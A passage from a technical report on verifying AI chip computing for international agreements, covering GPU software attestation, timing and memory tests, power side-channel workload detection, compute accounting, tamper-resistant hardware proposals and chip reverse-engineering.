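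*SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to AI chips, testing it on Nvidia's A100, the generation before the H100. SAGE ("Software-based Attestation for GPU Execution") is meant to let a customer check that the right program ran on a GPU even if a remote attacker controls the server's software. It assumes that the chip's firmware can be trusted.

### How the checksum works

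The verifier in SAGE is a small program on the host computer that runs in an enclave, an area of an Intel processor isolated from the rest of the machine. The verifier copies a second program, the verification function, into the GPU's memory and sends a different random challenge to each of the A100's 108 processing blocks.

Each thread on the GPU uses its challenge to fill its registers, the chip's fastest storage, with pseudo-random values. It then repeats a short loop that reads a word from memory at a position that depends on the running checksum, and adds the word to the checksum. One altered word therefore changes both the checksum and the positions that the thread reads next. Each read takes 250 to 500 clock cycles, and while it waits, the thread does shifts and additions that also feed into the result. The GPU combines the results of all the threads into one value. The verifier does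 the same calculation, compares the answers and checks how long the GPU took to answer.

The function is designed to leave no spare capacity where an attacker could hide extra work. It uses all the processing blocks and registers, so any added code would have to keep its data in slower memory, which takes about 30 cycles to reach instead of 4.

The checksum function also has to be the fastest possible implementation. Otherwise, an attacker could write a faster one and use the time saved to hide a change. Nvidia publishes little about the A100's native instructions, so Ivanov and colleagues worked out their format from samples and generated the machine code directly. Their version ran about 230 per cent faster than one produced by Nvidia's tools at the highest optimisation setting. A deadline based on the slower version would have allowed more than twice the time needed.

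If the GPU passes, it and the verifier establish a shared key, and the GPU accepts only commands authenticated with that key. The A100 has no built-in secret that could protect this exchange, so the protocol uses the checksum as a short-lived secret, assuming nobody else could have computed it in time.

### Results on the A100

The reference version took 0.4941 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.0009 seconds over 100 runs. Ivanov and colleagues set the deadline 2.5 standard deviations above the average, at 0.4964 seconds. They simulated tampering by adding one do-nothing instruction to a loop of 428 instructions, which raised the average to 0.4977 seconds. The minimum they report for the altered version was 0.4966 seconds, 0.2 milliseconds past the deadline.

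| Version of the function | Average time on GPU | Share of GPU's peak | Verifier's calculation, AMD server | Verifier's calculation, Intel server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.4941 s | 99% | 21.6 s | 102 s |
| Reference plus one idle instruction | 0.4977 s | 98% | 21.6 s | 102 s |
| Rewrites its own code | 0.1309 s | 75% | 10 s | 47 s |
| Rewrites its own code, with an inner loop | 12.40 s | 100% | 497 s | 2,337 s |

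Untampered code would miss the deadline about 0.5 per cent of the time, and the verifier would then run the check again. That hardly matters to a customer with one GPU, but a verifier checking 100,000 chips would get about 500 false alarms in the first round, and two or three in the second if the delays were independent. If each chip received its own challenge, one AMD server of the type used in the study would take 25 days to compute the expected answers, though many servers could share the work.

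Because the function reads memory at random, it can also miss a change. Ivanov and colleagues calculate a 0.85 per cent chance that it never reads a given word, which they consider negligible. A second check with a new challenge would reduce the chance to about 0.007 per cent.

An attacker could also run altered code while computing the checksum over a clean copy elsewhere in memory. To prevent this, the third and fourth versions in the table rewrite one of their own instructions on every pass, using the current checksum, so the GPU has to run the same code it reads. However, the A100 picks up a rewritten instruction only after other code has pushed the old one out of its cache. The loop therefore had to be very long, which slowed the GPU to 75 per cent of its peak and left room for an attacker to add instructions. Adding an inner loop restored full speed, but the verifier then needed more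 than eight minutes to compute the answer on the AMD server and 39 on the Intel one. Ivanov and colleagues considered this impractical.

Therefore, none of the versions they tested combined a tight deadline with protection against copying at a reasonable overhead. They believe Nvidia could fix this by adding an instruction that clears the cache, which would require little or no change to the chip.

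After a successful check, SAGE slows the customer's work only modestly. It added less than 5 per cent to the running time of GPU tasks that took more than about 14 milliseconds, and about 2.2 milliseconds per gigabyte to data loading time. These figures exclude the overhead of encryption.

### Objections and the researchers' answers

Ivanov and colleagues discuss several possible attacks on their design, including a mathematical shortcut for the checksum. Their defense is to use random memory reads to break up the long chains of arithmetic, which is meant to make any shortcut add more work than it saves. They have not proved that it does. A method by Gligor and Woo could provide a proof, but nobody had yet adapted it to GPUs.

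An attacker might also wait until the check is over and then replace the program. SAGE therefore starts the customer's program from the last step of the verification function, and the verifier repeats the check before launching another program. A customer cares what the GPU does only until the job ends, but a treaty verifier would care about the whole month. Checking a chip once a minute would take about 0.8 per cent of its time, but the verifier would still need to find out what the chip did between checks.

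Even after a successful check, another program could use any capacity that the customer's program leaves idle, so Ivanov and colleagues ask customers to write programs that fill the GPU.

The most important objection for an agreement is that a faster GPU could compute the answer for the tested chip. If both GPUs are in the same computer, the verifier can check the most powerful one first and work down. If the faster one is elsewhere, Ivanov and colleagues rely on network delay and suggest shortening the check until the delay outweighs any time saved. Their half-second version is probably too long, because a GPU 10 per cent faster than the A100 would save about 45 milliseconds, far longer than a message takes to cross a data centre.

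They also recommend using software-based attestation alongside the attestation Nvidia now offers from a root of trust, because researchers have found flaws in several hardware schemes and the customer is protected as long as either method is secure.

### When the chip's speed is in dispute

SAGE assumes that the verifier knows the GPU's model, number of cores, memory design and clock speed. Ivanov and colleagues consider this realistic when the customer or a trusted cloud provider manages the hardware. They also assume that the firmware is sound, that attackers cannot use undocumented features of the GPU, and that no more powerful machine helps compute the answer.

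An agreement that caps computing power cannot take the chip's speed for granted, because speed is what the verifier is trying to establish. Let W be the work in the checksum, X any hidden extra work, and v the chip's speed. The time the verifier measures is

T = (W + X) / v

A verifier that knows the chip's speed v can calculate the amount of work X from the time taken. Without v, it can't use the time to tell a chip that does only the required work from a faster chip that does more, because both can take exactly the same time.

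SAGE's margins are so narrow that if the A100's clock ran only 0.3 per cent faster than the verifier believed, the version with the extra instruction would meet the deadline on average. A chip running at 1.4 times its declared speed would finish the checksum in 71 per cent of the expected time and could use the other 29 per cent for something else. Firmware with a hidden faster mode could pass by running the whole check at the declared speed.

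A timed challenge can still show that a chip is at least as fast as its owner claims. SAGE's checksum is poorly suited to this because it uses ordinary integer arithmetic, whereas an AI chip's TPP comes mainly from its tensor cores, the units that multiply matrices. A matrix multiplication would be a better test. Multiplying two square matrices with 32,768 rows in the standard way takes 32,768³, or about 35.2 trillion, multiply-accumulates. If a chip returned the correct 16-bit result in 0.1 seconds, its TPP would have to be at least

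2 × 352 × 16 ≈ 11,260

An H200 running at its full dense rate would take about 0.07 seconds. The test would suit verifying a transfer of chips between states, provided no other machine helped with the computation, but like any benchmark it would not suit verifying a cap.

### Newer timing tests

Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, tested whether timed challenges could reveal that a GPU was busy with other work, without trusting the host or the GPU's firmware. On an H100 and an older, smaller T4, they timed searches for a number that meets a rare condition, large matrix multiplications, and chains of calculations in which each step needs the previous result. The answers generally took longer when a language model was running on the same chip, and larger models caused longer delays.

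Search times vary widely because finding the answer is a matter of luck. They follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its average, so the average of n searches has a relative uncertainty of 1/√n. Estimating the average to within 1 per cent would take about 10,000 searches, while the time for a single run of SAGE's reference version varied by only about 0.2 per cent. The step-by-step chains gave much steadier times than the searches.

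Monfared and colleagues also tested whether data had stayed in a GPU's own memory. They stored 60 gigabytes of random data on an H100 and, at random moments, asked the GPU for a result that depended on it. The answer took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the host computer's memory instead. Running Qwen2.5-72B, a large language model, forced some of the data out of the GPU's memory and visibly delayed the answer.

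This test used little extra power and barely slowed the other work, but it permanently occupied 60 gigabytes of memory. Monfared and colleagues did not set formal thresholds or measure how often the method would raise false alarms or miss violations. They describe the results as statistical signals, not proof. The method also depends on the speed gap between the GPU's memory and its connection to the host, so moved data would be harder to notice if the connection were faster than the owner had declared.

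*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) used timing to check which type of GPU a cloud company had rented out. The test measured how long each processing block took to read from different regions of memory. On the V100, Nvidia's data-centre chip before the A100, the blocks showed no division. On the H200, they formed two groups of 66, and reading across the divide took 31 extra clock cycles. On the newer B200, which joins two pieces of silicon in one package, they formed two groups of 74, and reading across took 30 extra cycles.

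A verifier could use these patterns, without relying on Nvidia's signature, to catch a company that supplied one generation of chip and charged for another. Alpay and Alpay also found a finer pattern that stayed stable through six hours of heavy use on one consumer GPU. They distinguished that GPU from one of a different model, but they rely on earlier research for telling apart two chips of the same model. They do not try to prove that the firmware is genuine. A verifier who trusted Nvidia could look up the specifications of the identified model, but the pattern would not reveal a hidden faster mode.

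### Filling memory and testing whole clusters

Baker and colleagues suggest that monitoring devices on a cluster's network could also check the memory of the whole cluster. The devices would send the cluster enough random data to fill most of its memory, then ask for it back. Random data is incompressible, so a cluster that returned it must have stored all of it somewhere. If the data was in the chips' own memory, that memory had little room for an undeclared model at that moment.

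A server with eight H200s has 1,128 gigabytes of GPU memory. Filling it at 100 gigabytes per second, roughly the speed that Baker and colleagues give for connections between servers, would take about 11 seconds, and reading the data back would take about another 11. The owner would have to interrupt normal work for the check. The verifier would also need to rule out that the data was stored elsewhere, such as in the host's memory, and the delay that Monfared and colleagues measured might help with that. Like a speed test, the check can only establish a minimum, because a chip with more memory than its owner had declared could return all the data and still have space left.

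*Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) reports the first experiments on a related idea, in which a device proves that it has erased its memory. The existing methods were feasible, though they could take several seconds on slow devices, and no method was best in every setting. The paper covers cheap internet-connected devices, which have far less memory than an AI server.

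*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) raises the possibility of using a timed task to check that a large group of chips is still together in one data centre and that nobody has resold or dispersed them. The verifier would set a proof-of-work task, which takes a lot of computing to solve but very little to check, and make it so large and the deadline so short that only many chips in one place could finish in time. Chips in different cities can easily divide up a simple search, so the task would need to be one that long-distance communication slows down.

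Nobody appears to have published a test of either proposal on a cluster of AI chips. The proof-of-work task would also require the verifier to know how fast each chip is. Suppose the verifier set a deadline that 10,000 chips could barely meet at their declared speed. If the chips were really 1.4 times as fast, about 7,150 of them could meet it, and the owner could have moved the rest without failing the test.

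## Compute accounting with power meters and other outside sensors

Power draw, heat and electromagnetic emissions are side channels, physical traces of a chip's activity that a sensor can detect without help from the chip's software. A timed challenge, by contrast, relies on an answer that the chip itself sends back. In a July 2025 RAND working paper, Baker and colleagues propose using side channels to audit AI data centres, so that a verifier does not have to trust the chips' firmware.

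Baker and colleagues propose compute accounting, which compares the computing that a set of chips did with the amount that the declared work needed. A power meter cannot show that a computation produced the model its owner says it did, so they would have the verifier rerun randomly chosen segments of the declared work on chips that it controls. Compute accounting covers only chips monitored by sensors, so finding undeclared data centres is a separate task.

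### Utilisation

A chip's utilisation is the share of its peak rate that it achieves. Baker and colleagues say it ranges from below 1 per cent to about 90 per cent, depending on the task, hardware and programming. Outside sensors do not measure utilisation directly.

Utilisation also comes in two versions. Model operations are the distinct calculations that a model's mathematics requires. Hardware operations are all the calculations that the chip carries out, including repeats. Training programs often repeat a calculation because fetching the stored result would take longer. Counting only model operations gives the model FLOP utilisation, or MFU, and counting everything gives the hardware FLOP utilisation, or HFU. (A FLOP is a floating-point operation, the usual kind of arithmetic in AI.)

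Suppose a chip with a peak of 1,000 trillion operations per second carries out 600 trillion per second, of which 100 trillion are repeats. Its HFU is 60 per cent, its MFU is 50 per cent, and the ratio of HFU to MFU is 1.2. The owner declares model operations, but a power meter responds to hardware operations, so the verifier has to convert one into the other.

### The three options

Option A compares hours. The verifier counts the hours for which the chips were active, for example with an electricity meter on each server's power supply, and calculates how many of them the declared work explains:

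Chip-hours accounted for = declared model operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × MFU)

The verifier sets the assumed MFU at the level a skilled programmer could reach. If the figure is too low, an efficient owner can finish the declared work early and use the spare hours for something else. If it is too high, honest owners appear to be hiding work. For example, when the verifier assumes 60 per cent and the owner reaches only 50, the declared work accounts for 83 per cent of the hours and leaves 17 per cent unexplained. Baker and colleagues would base the figure on what similar programs have achieved and help owners reach it, perhaps with compensation.

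Option B estimates hardware operations from the chips' power draw:

Total hardware operations = ∫ P(t) × E(t) dt

Here P(t) is the power at each moment and E(t) is the number of operations the chip completes per joule of energy. The verifier compares this total with

Hardware operations accounted for = declared model operations × (HFU ÷ MFU)

The most cautious ratio is 1, which allows for no repeats. An honest owner whose true ratio was 1.2 could then explain only five-sixths of its operations. An agreement could cap the ratio, but a cap of 1 would make training considerably less efficient. Inference (running a finished model) normally involves no repeats, so option B suits it better.

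Option C uses the detailed pattern of a physical measurement over time:

Chip-hours accounted for = chip-hours with the physical signature expected of the declared work

The signature might be changes in power draw, or the rate at which data enters and leaves. To learn it, the verifier could run the declared programs on its own similar chips. Baker and colleagues suggest that an owner might be able to do the work in fewer chip-hours while keeping the signature, and they recommend research on whether this is feasible.

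The verifier could use option C alongside either of the others. For example, an owner who found a way to beat the MFU assumed in option A might also change the pattern of power draw. Options A and B conflict in training. Option A assumes the highest possible MFU, but a training program that avoids all repeats, as option B assumes, will not reach it.

### The effect of a false peak figure

Option A depends on the peak rate that the owner declares. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 chips for a 30-day month, or 7.2 million chip-hours. The owner declares a peak of 1,000 trillion operations per second, close to an H200's dense 16-bit rate, which is 3.6 × 10^18 per hour. The verifier assumes an MFU of 50 per cent and confirms that the declared work took 1.296 × 10^25 model operations. The formula gives

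1.296 × 10^25 ÷ (3.6 × 10^18 × 0.5) = 7.2 million chip-hours

The account balances exactly. It would still balance if the chips' true peak performance were higher than declared, but the declared work would have taken less time than the account shows.

| True peak ÷ declared peak | Chip-hours the declared work took | Chip-hours left over | Undeclared operations possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 7.2 million | none | none |
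| 1.1 | 6.5 million | 0.7 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 1.4 | 5.1 million | 2.1 million | 5.2 × 10^24 |
| 2.0 | 3.6 million | 3.6 million | 1.3 × 10^25 |

If the true peak is k times the declared one, the declared work leaves a share 1 − 1/k of the month unused. The last row exceeds the 10^25 operations above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Under option A, the electricity meters would not reveal any of this, because they show only that the chips were active for a total of 7.2 million hours, which is true in every row.

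Underestimating the MFU has the same effect, because the formula multiplies it by the peak. Overstating the peak would only hurt the owner, because the owner's work would then account for too few hours.

### Checking the peak figure

Baker and colleagues would check a chip's peak speed approximately by comparing it with known reference chips, but they do not specify which features to compare. Chip area, manufacturing process and power draw limit speed, and a verifier can observe them without the maker's help. This comparison would tend to overestimate the peak, because a chip may contain units that its maker has permanently disabled. Nvidia's H20, for example, shares its silicon with the much faster H100. Overestimating is the safer error under a cap, but the owner of slower chips would have to prove that they are slower.

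Baker and colleagues' more precise check, which involves taking sample chips apart, also needs a separate measurement of the clock speed, and they propose doing this electromagnetically. A circuit that switches at a given frequency emits radiation at that frequency and its multiples, so an antenna beside the rack could in principle measure the clock speed.

The reading would show only the current clock speed, so the antenna would have to stay in place to catch a faster mode that the owner used later. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) lists three ways for a verifier to know the clock speed: a signed report from the chip, clocks that the facility locks by policy, and an outside sensor such as the antenna. It concludes that nobody can deploy any of the three today. Mauricio Baker, who co-wrote it, is also the lead author of the RAND paper.

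### Telling workloads apart

Researchers have made more progress on recognising what kind of program a chip is running, which option C requires. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200. The probe is a coil that senses the current's magnetic field, so it works without the owner's cooperation. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open AI models in training and inference, and of 25 other workloads, including an idle chip.

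Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on models it had not seen. The clearest sign of training was a brief, deep dip in power when the program updates the model's parameters. The probe took 10 million measurements per second, but accuracy barely fell when they kept only one in 256, so a much simpler recorder might be enough.

Accuracy fell when they disguised training as inference. They tried four disguises in 680 further recordings, each time leaving the tested disguise out of the classifier's training data. The classifier caught at least 99 per cent of cases for three of the disguises, but only 48 to 88 per cent for the fourth, depending on the AI model. Adding a rule to detect the power dip raised this to at least 98 per cent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent.

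Gargiulo and Kulp compare these results with a 2026 study by Rahman and Tajdari, who used the chip's own readings of power, temperature and activity. Their classifier reached about 98 per cent accuracy, but only 43 per cent on the hardest disguise. The chip's owner could also falsify or replay these readings, because the owner controls the software that reports them. The outside probe avoids that problem, but needs physical access and probably continuous guarding.

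Both of these classifiers learned from examples of forbidden work. A verifier can instead record only the permitted work and treat anything different as undeclared. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this approach on an H200 with 23.4 hours of current recordings. The permitted work was idling and using one small model to read prompts and generate text. The monitor flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the recordings of AI training, including training disguised in five ways that were not in the data used to build the monitor.

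Kimpson also ran the monitor for a test day, in which 188 short stretches of training were hidden among declared inference. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. But the chip was idle for most of those hours and spent less than half an hour on declared inference alone, which is too short to rule out as many as six false alarms per hour. Even at one false alarm per 8.8 hours, monitors on 10,000 chips would produce about 1,100 false alarms per hour.

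The monitor's reliability depends on the recordings of permitted work. When Kimpson left idling out of them, the monitor stayed in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the time the chip was idle, so a verifier would at least notice the mistake. Recordings that contained some training were more dangerous, because the monitor could then miss hidden training and still raise no alarms on permitted work. In one check, the monitor flagged 29 per cent of the same permitted work on other days when its reference was recorded on a single day. Kimpson recommends that the verifier witness the recordings, repeat them over several days, and regularly test the monitor with known training.

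An alarm means that the chip did something its owner had not declared, though not necessarily training. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly under the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) nuclear safeguards, which triggers an investigation but does not prove a violation.

These experiments used one chip at a time. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) asked whether a single power meter on a whole data centre could reveal training. Thousands of chips training together alternate about once a second between heavy calculation and exchanging results, so the building's power draw rises and falls with them. The frequency drifts as chips slow down or warm up, so the detector uses a sonar technique for tracking a changing frequency.

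In simulations, the detector caught at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs in five minutes of data, with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. The meter needed to take only two readings per second. One of eight disguises evaded the detector in up to 73 per cent of five-minute periods. Over a full day, the detector still caught at least 87 per cent of the runs that used this disguise, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent per run. In small-scale tests, training a model equally well with this disguise took 93 to 267 per cent more computing.

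Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data centre, so all their power data came from a model of one. Their detector responds to the rhythm in power use that training produces, so other programs with a similar cycle also set it off.

In April 2026, Ansari noted that nobody had published a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power draw. Researchers have since made first estimates, but only from single chips and simulations. No comparable experiment seems to exist for heat. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier work that used electromagnetic emissions to spot abnormal programs on embedded devices, the small computers inside other equipment. Nobody appears to have tested this on an AI chip with altered firmware.

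None of these studies was meant to measure a chip's speed. By design, the classifiers and Kimpson's monitor use the pattern of the current and not its strength, so they would detect a chip running the same program faster only if the speed changed the pattern.

### Counting operations from power

Option B needs a number of operations, and power draw turns out to be a poor guide to it. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues measured an Nvidia A100, using the chip's own energy counter as a laboratory instrument in place of an outside meter. They start from a simple model:

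Power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

A verifier who knew the energy per operation could calculate a chip's rate of operations from its power draw, but that energy varies widely with the number format, the values in the calculation, the location of the data and the chip's voltage. In one set of measurements, it ranged from 0.79 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for an 8-bit operation to 19.5 for a 32-bit one.

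If the verifier can confirm that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, the range narrows to between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation, which still gives an owner room to hide work. Suppose the declared work takes 42 per cent of an A100's 16-bit capacity of 312 trillion operations per second. Over one second, that is 131 trillion operations, which could use anywhere from 144 to 287 joules. The chip's overhead adds another 41 joules of uncertainty, so the verifier must tolerate about 184 joules that might have powered hidden work. At 0.51 picojoules for the least energy-intensive hidden operation, that is enough for about 361 trillion operations, or 1.16 times the chip's full 16-bit capacity.

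Hidden work can exceed the capacity because the A100 runs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. In this example, the hidden work would fill all the time the declared work left free, so the power reading would not rule out anything the chip could physically have done.

The 1.16 figure is an upper bound because it combines the worst case for every uncertain quantity, and there may be no real program that reaches them all at once. To test how much work could be hidden in practice, Kimpson and colleagues built pairs of runs that used the same energy, one honest and one with hidden work. The most they hid was 0.41 of the chip's capacity, so the true maximum for this chip lies between 0.41 and 1.16. Further knowledge or assumptions lower the upper bound.

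| What the verifier knows or assumes, each row adding to the one above | Most hidden work it could miss, as a share of 16-bit capacity |
|---|---|
| Power draw, and the number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| Energy use of the declared work, from rerunning it on its own chips at a known clock speed | 0.34 |
| Hidden work resembles two AI model configurations that the researchers measured | 0.071 |
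| The chip stayed loaded with work throughout | 0.059 |

The second row is not yet achievable because it requires knowing the clock speed. Otherwise the owner could run the declared work at a different voltage from the verifier, and the bound would stay at about 1. The third row is an assumption about what a cheater wants, which no measurement can confirm. The measurements also covered only one model of chip. Three other A100s agreed with the first to within 2 to 3 per cent, but a verifier rerunning the work on another maker's chips would probably see a larger difference.

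These results fit the RAND paper, in which Baker and colleagues expected outside measurement to leave significant error bars and thought it most useful where a small share of undeclared computing would not matter much. An agreement could tolerate 5.9 per cent more easily than 116 per cent, but a power meter and a format check can currently achieve only the larger figure.

### Who trusts the sensor

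A sensor's readings are useful for verification only if both sides accept them. The owner could tamper with the sensor or bring in power that it does not measure. Kimpson's probe, for example, covered the chip's power cables but missed the current that the chip drew through its slot in the server. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors look for hidden cables and unmetered generators, and compare the readings with the building's cooling and electrical equipment.

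The owner has to worry about spying and sabotage. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies in which researchers used physical side channels to recover a neural network's structure and parameters, and even users' text. A sensor precise enough to recognise a training run might therefore reveal how the owner trains its models.

Baker and colleagues propose that both sides vet the devices together. All parties would use the same design, perhaps developed jointly, which would be as simple as possible and open to inspection. The owner could scan the devices, take a random sample apart, oversee their manufacture and keep them off any outside network. The verifier would rely on tamper-evident enclosures and regular inspections. As in IAEA practice, inspectors would read the devices' records on site under the owner's supervision, and the owner could examine a random sample of the devices for unauthorised functions.

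Metering each chip separately would take millions of sensors, since Nvidia alone shipped an estimated 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. It may also require a new part between each chip and its power supply. Metering each rack or building would be far cheaper, but the readings would include power used by other processors, network equipment and perhaps cooling, which the verifier would have to estimate and subtract.

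### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear warhead inspectors face the same conflict. They want proof that an object is a real warhead, but the owner will not reveal its design. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (2026), a working draft published for comment, describes two devices that researchers built to resolve this conflict. CIVET analyses radiation measurements from a warhead with jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides can fully inspect, and shows inspectors only a yes-or-no answer. TRIS does a similar job with custom hardware that performs a single type of comparison.

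Both devices do one narrow, fixed task. According to the overview, arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. There is still no accepted way to prove that an electronic system has no hidden weaknesses. An electricity meter may be simple enough to trust, but a computer that compares thousands of AI workloads with recorded signatures is much harder to vet.

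Warhead verification also has an equivalent to Kimpson's recordings of permitted work. In one approach, inspectors compare each warhead with a template, a set of measurements from a warhead they accept as genuine. The hard part is proving that the template is genuine. AI work adds another difficulty because it keeps changing. An owner who serves many models would have to declare and record each kind of work, and Kimpson did not test how that burden grows with the number of kinds.

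### FlexHEG and its guarantee processor

The FlexHEG proposal would put an AI chip and an additional "guarantee processor" inside a tamper-proof enclosure. The processor would monitor the chip's traffic, so it could count operations more directly than by estimating them from power. Ansari notes that it could also avoid counting the same operations twice. Petrie and colleagues described the design in an April 2025 report for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency.

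Baker and colleagues group FlexHEG with network taps, devices that record the data passing between chips. They warn that the strongest taps would require makers to redesign the hardware next to the AI chip, some of which is in the same package as the chip. Taps that sit further away are easier to add but capture less of the traffic. A tap is also of little use if the chips encrypt their data and the owner doesn't share the key.

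Ansari's April 2026 survey rates counting operations on or beside the chip, including FlexHEG, as requiring research and development, its category for ideas that are technically plausible but have no working prototype. For the near term, Ansari favours adapting the performance counters already in AI chips. These would suit domestic rules with cooperative companies, but Ansari considers them the weakest option against a hostile owner because firmware controls access to them. Agreements that need more assurance would use enclosed designs like FlexHEG.

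FlexHEG moves the problem of trust from the AI chip to the guarantee processor. That processor can be much simpler than the chip, but rival states would still have to agree that the finished device contained nothing hidden.

### A design without shared chips

The 2026 overview rejects that requirement and recommends that researchers largely stop trying to build processors that two rival states could both trust. One reason is that researchers have hidden malicious changes in a chip by altering only the chemical treatment of its silicon. This leaves the layout intact and is nearly impossible to detect, even with an electron microscope. In the proposed system, each state would trust only its own computers, and the two states would check each other's results.

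Network taps would copy the data entering and leaving a group of AI servers and reduce it to hashes, the short fingerprints that attestation also uses. The verifier would receive only the hashes, and the owner would keep the data. Later, the verifier would choose some hashes at random, and the owner would have to supply the matching data to a sealed room inside its own data centre. Computers in the room would check the data against the hashes, rerun the work and determine whether the agreement allowed it.

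The room would hold at least three separate sets of computers, one trusted by the owner, one by the verifier and one by a third party. A result could leave only if all of them agreed. Both sides would need to inspect only simple optical parts, such as one-way optical links and fused glass fibres that split a light signal so that each side sees the same message.

The system is meant to work with existing AI chips and mostly off-the-shelf equipment. The draft aims for a cost below 10 per cent of the monitored hardware, ideally below 1 per cent, and for deployment in weeks or months. Nobody has yet built the whole system. It also depends on guards, cameras and inspections, because the owner could otherwise bypass a tap with another cable.

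One reader who commented on the draft objected that rerunning work exactly would require owners to freeze all their software, which would slow honest users as much as cheaters. The author replied that common inference software already gives repeatable results. The reader accepted this for inference but not for training, where each step depends on the previous ones and it is harder to check a sample quickly.

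More than one reader criticized the draft over false alarms. It would use AI models to judge whether the sampled work broke the rules, and the models would sometimes be wrong. A cheater could then stay within the expected error rate until the verifier learned to ignore the alarms. The draft acknowledges that the verifier cannot tell from a mismatch whether the cause was a technical fault or cheating, and it leaves the investigation procedure for later. Baker and colleagues' sensors would raise the same problem.

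Another reader asked about training spread over several data centres, where the connections between sites carry enormous amounts of data and are hard to secure. The author suggested sampling the connections at random, and expected very large single sites to make such training less necessary. The system also cannot find data centres that the verifier does not know about. The author agreed that this is an important problem but left it out of the draft's scope.

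The draft briefly outlines resource accounting, in which the verifier would simulate the owner's hardware and compare its capacity with the work the hardware produced. The simulation would need the chips' true speed and memory. It could go wrong in the same way as the RAND paper's option A if the peak figure were false.

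## Taking sample chips apart to compare them with their design

A verifier who distrusts a chip's maker can test the declared peak rate by destroying a few chips. Technicians remove a chip's layers one at a time, photograph each layer with an electron microscope, and compare the pictures with the design the maker disclosed. The result does not depend on anything the chip reports about itself. Baker and colleagues point out that the semiconductor industry already uses these techniques to investigate faulty products and in lawsuits over copied designs.

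### From silicon to circuit diagram

A chip's transistors are at the bottom, with layers of metal wiring above them. Most of the transistors form standard cells, small circuits that each perform one simple logical operation. The maker's layout file records where every cell and wire is, and a netlist records which cells are connected.

*SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a review of 187 papers on reading circuits back from hardware, describes five stages. Technicians remove the packaging, usually with acid, and strip the layers by etching, polishing or ion beams. They often cut through one chip first to learn how thick each layer is. They photograph each layer as a grid of small overlapping tiles because the microscope has a narrow field of view. Software joins the tiles, lines up the layers, picks out the wires and transistors, and traces the connections to produce a netlist. Dust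 or uneven polishing can permanently spoil part of a layer, so a perfect result requires several copies of the same chip.

Baker and colleagues divide the comparison into checking whether the pictures match the claimed layout and checking whether that layout matches the claimed circuit. For the second check, the verifier could extract the circuit from the layout or rerun the software that turned the maker's design into a layout. The software may produce a slightly different layout each time, and running it on a single modern design can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores. The RAND paper lists matching a scanned layout to the maker's design code among the problems that still need research.

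### Counting the arithmetic units

NVIDIA attributes the H100's speed-up over the A100 to faster processing blocks, more of them, and a higher clock speed. Pictures of the silicon can establish the first two. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Launches Hopper H100, World's Largest AI And Compute Accelerator* reports that the H100's full design has 144 blocks with four tensor cores each, but that the product has only 132 working blocks. NVIDIA's advertised dense 16-bit rate equals 4,096 operations per block per clock tick. A verifier who confirmed that figure by identifying the multipliers in one block could multiply it by 132 to get 540,672 operations per tick for the whole chip.

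The pictures do not show the clock speed, because the clock signal exists only while the chip is running. To calculate the maximum clock speed from the layout, the verifier would need the factory's data on how quickly its transistors switch, and the result would change with voltage and temperature. The verifier therefore still needs a separate measurement, such as the antenna reading described in the previous section. The table shows how much the H100's TPP depends on the clock speed.

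| Clock speed | TPP with 132 blocks | TPP with all 144 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 1.83 GHz, the H100's speed for 16-bit work | 15,800 | 17,300 |
| 1.98 GHz, its highest listed speed | 17,100 | 18,700 |
| Speed needed to reach a TPP of 21,000 | 2.43 GHz | 2.23 GHz |

The pictures would show all 144 blocks. Unless the verifier can confirm that fuses have disabled the 12 spare ones, it has to count them too, which raises the ceiling by 9 per cent.

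To work out memory bandwidth, the verifier can likewise count the memory connections in the pictures but must find the speed of each one by other means. The full design has 12 memory controllers, each 512 bits wide, and the H100 uses ten of them.

### The Red Team vs. Blue Team experiment

Puschner, Moos and colleagues ran the main public test of this kind of comparison, reported in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023). They looked for hardware Trojans, malicious changes to a chip's circuits, and assumed that the designer was honest but that the chips might be altered in a factory or in transit.

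Moos had designed four chips during his doctoral research and had them made in four manufacturing generations, from 90 nanometres down to 28. (A smaller number means a newer, denser generation.) Nobody could add a Trojan to a finished chip, so he altered the design files instead, as Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips* explains. Each chip differed from its file in ten cells. Four were logic cells where the file showed only filler, and six were a different type from those in the file. His colleagues had to find the differences without knowing where they were.

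The researchers removed the silicon from the back of each chip and photographed only the lowest layer, which holds the cells. They did not check the wiring above it.

| Generation | Cells checked | Area | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 2.1 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 1.8 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
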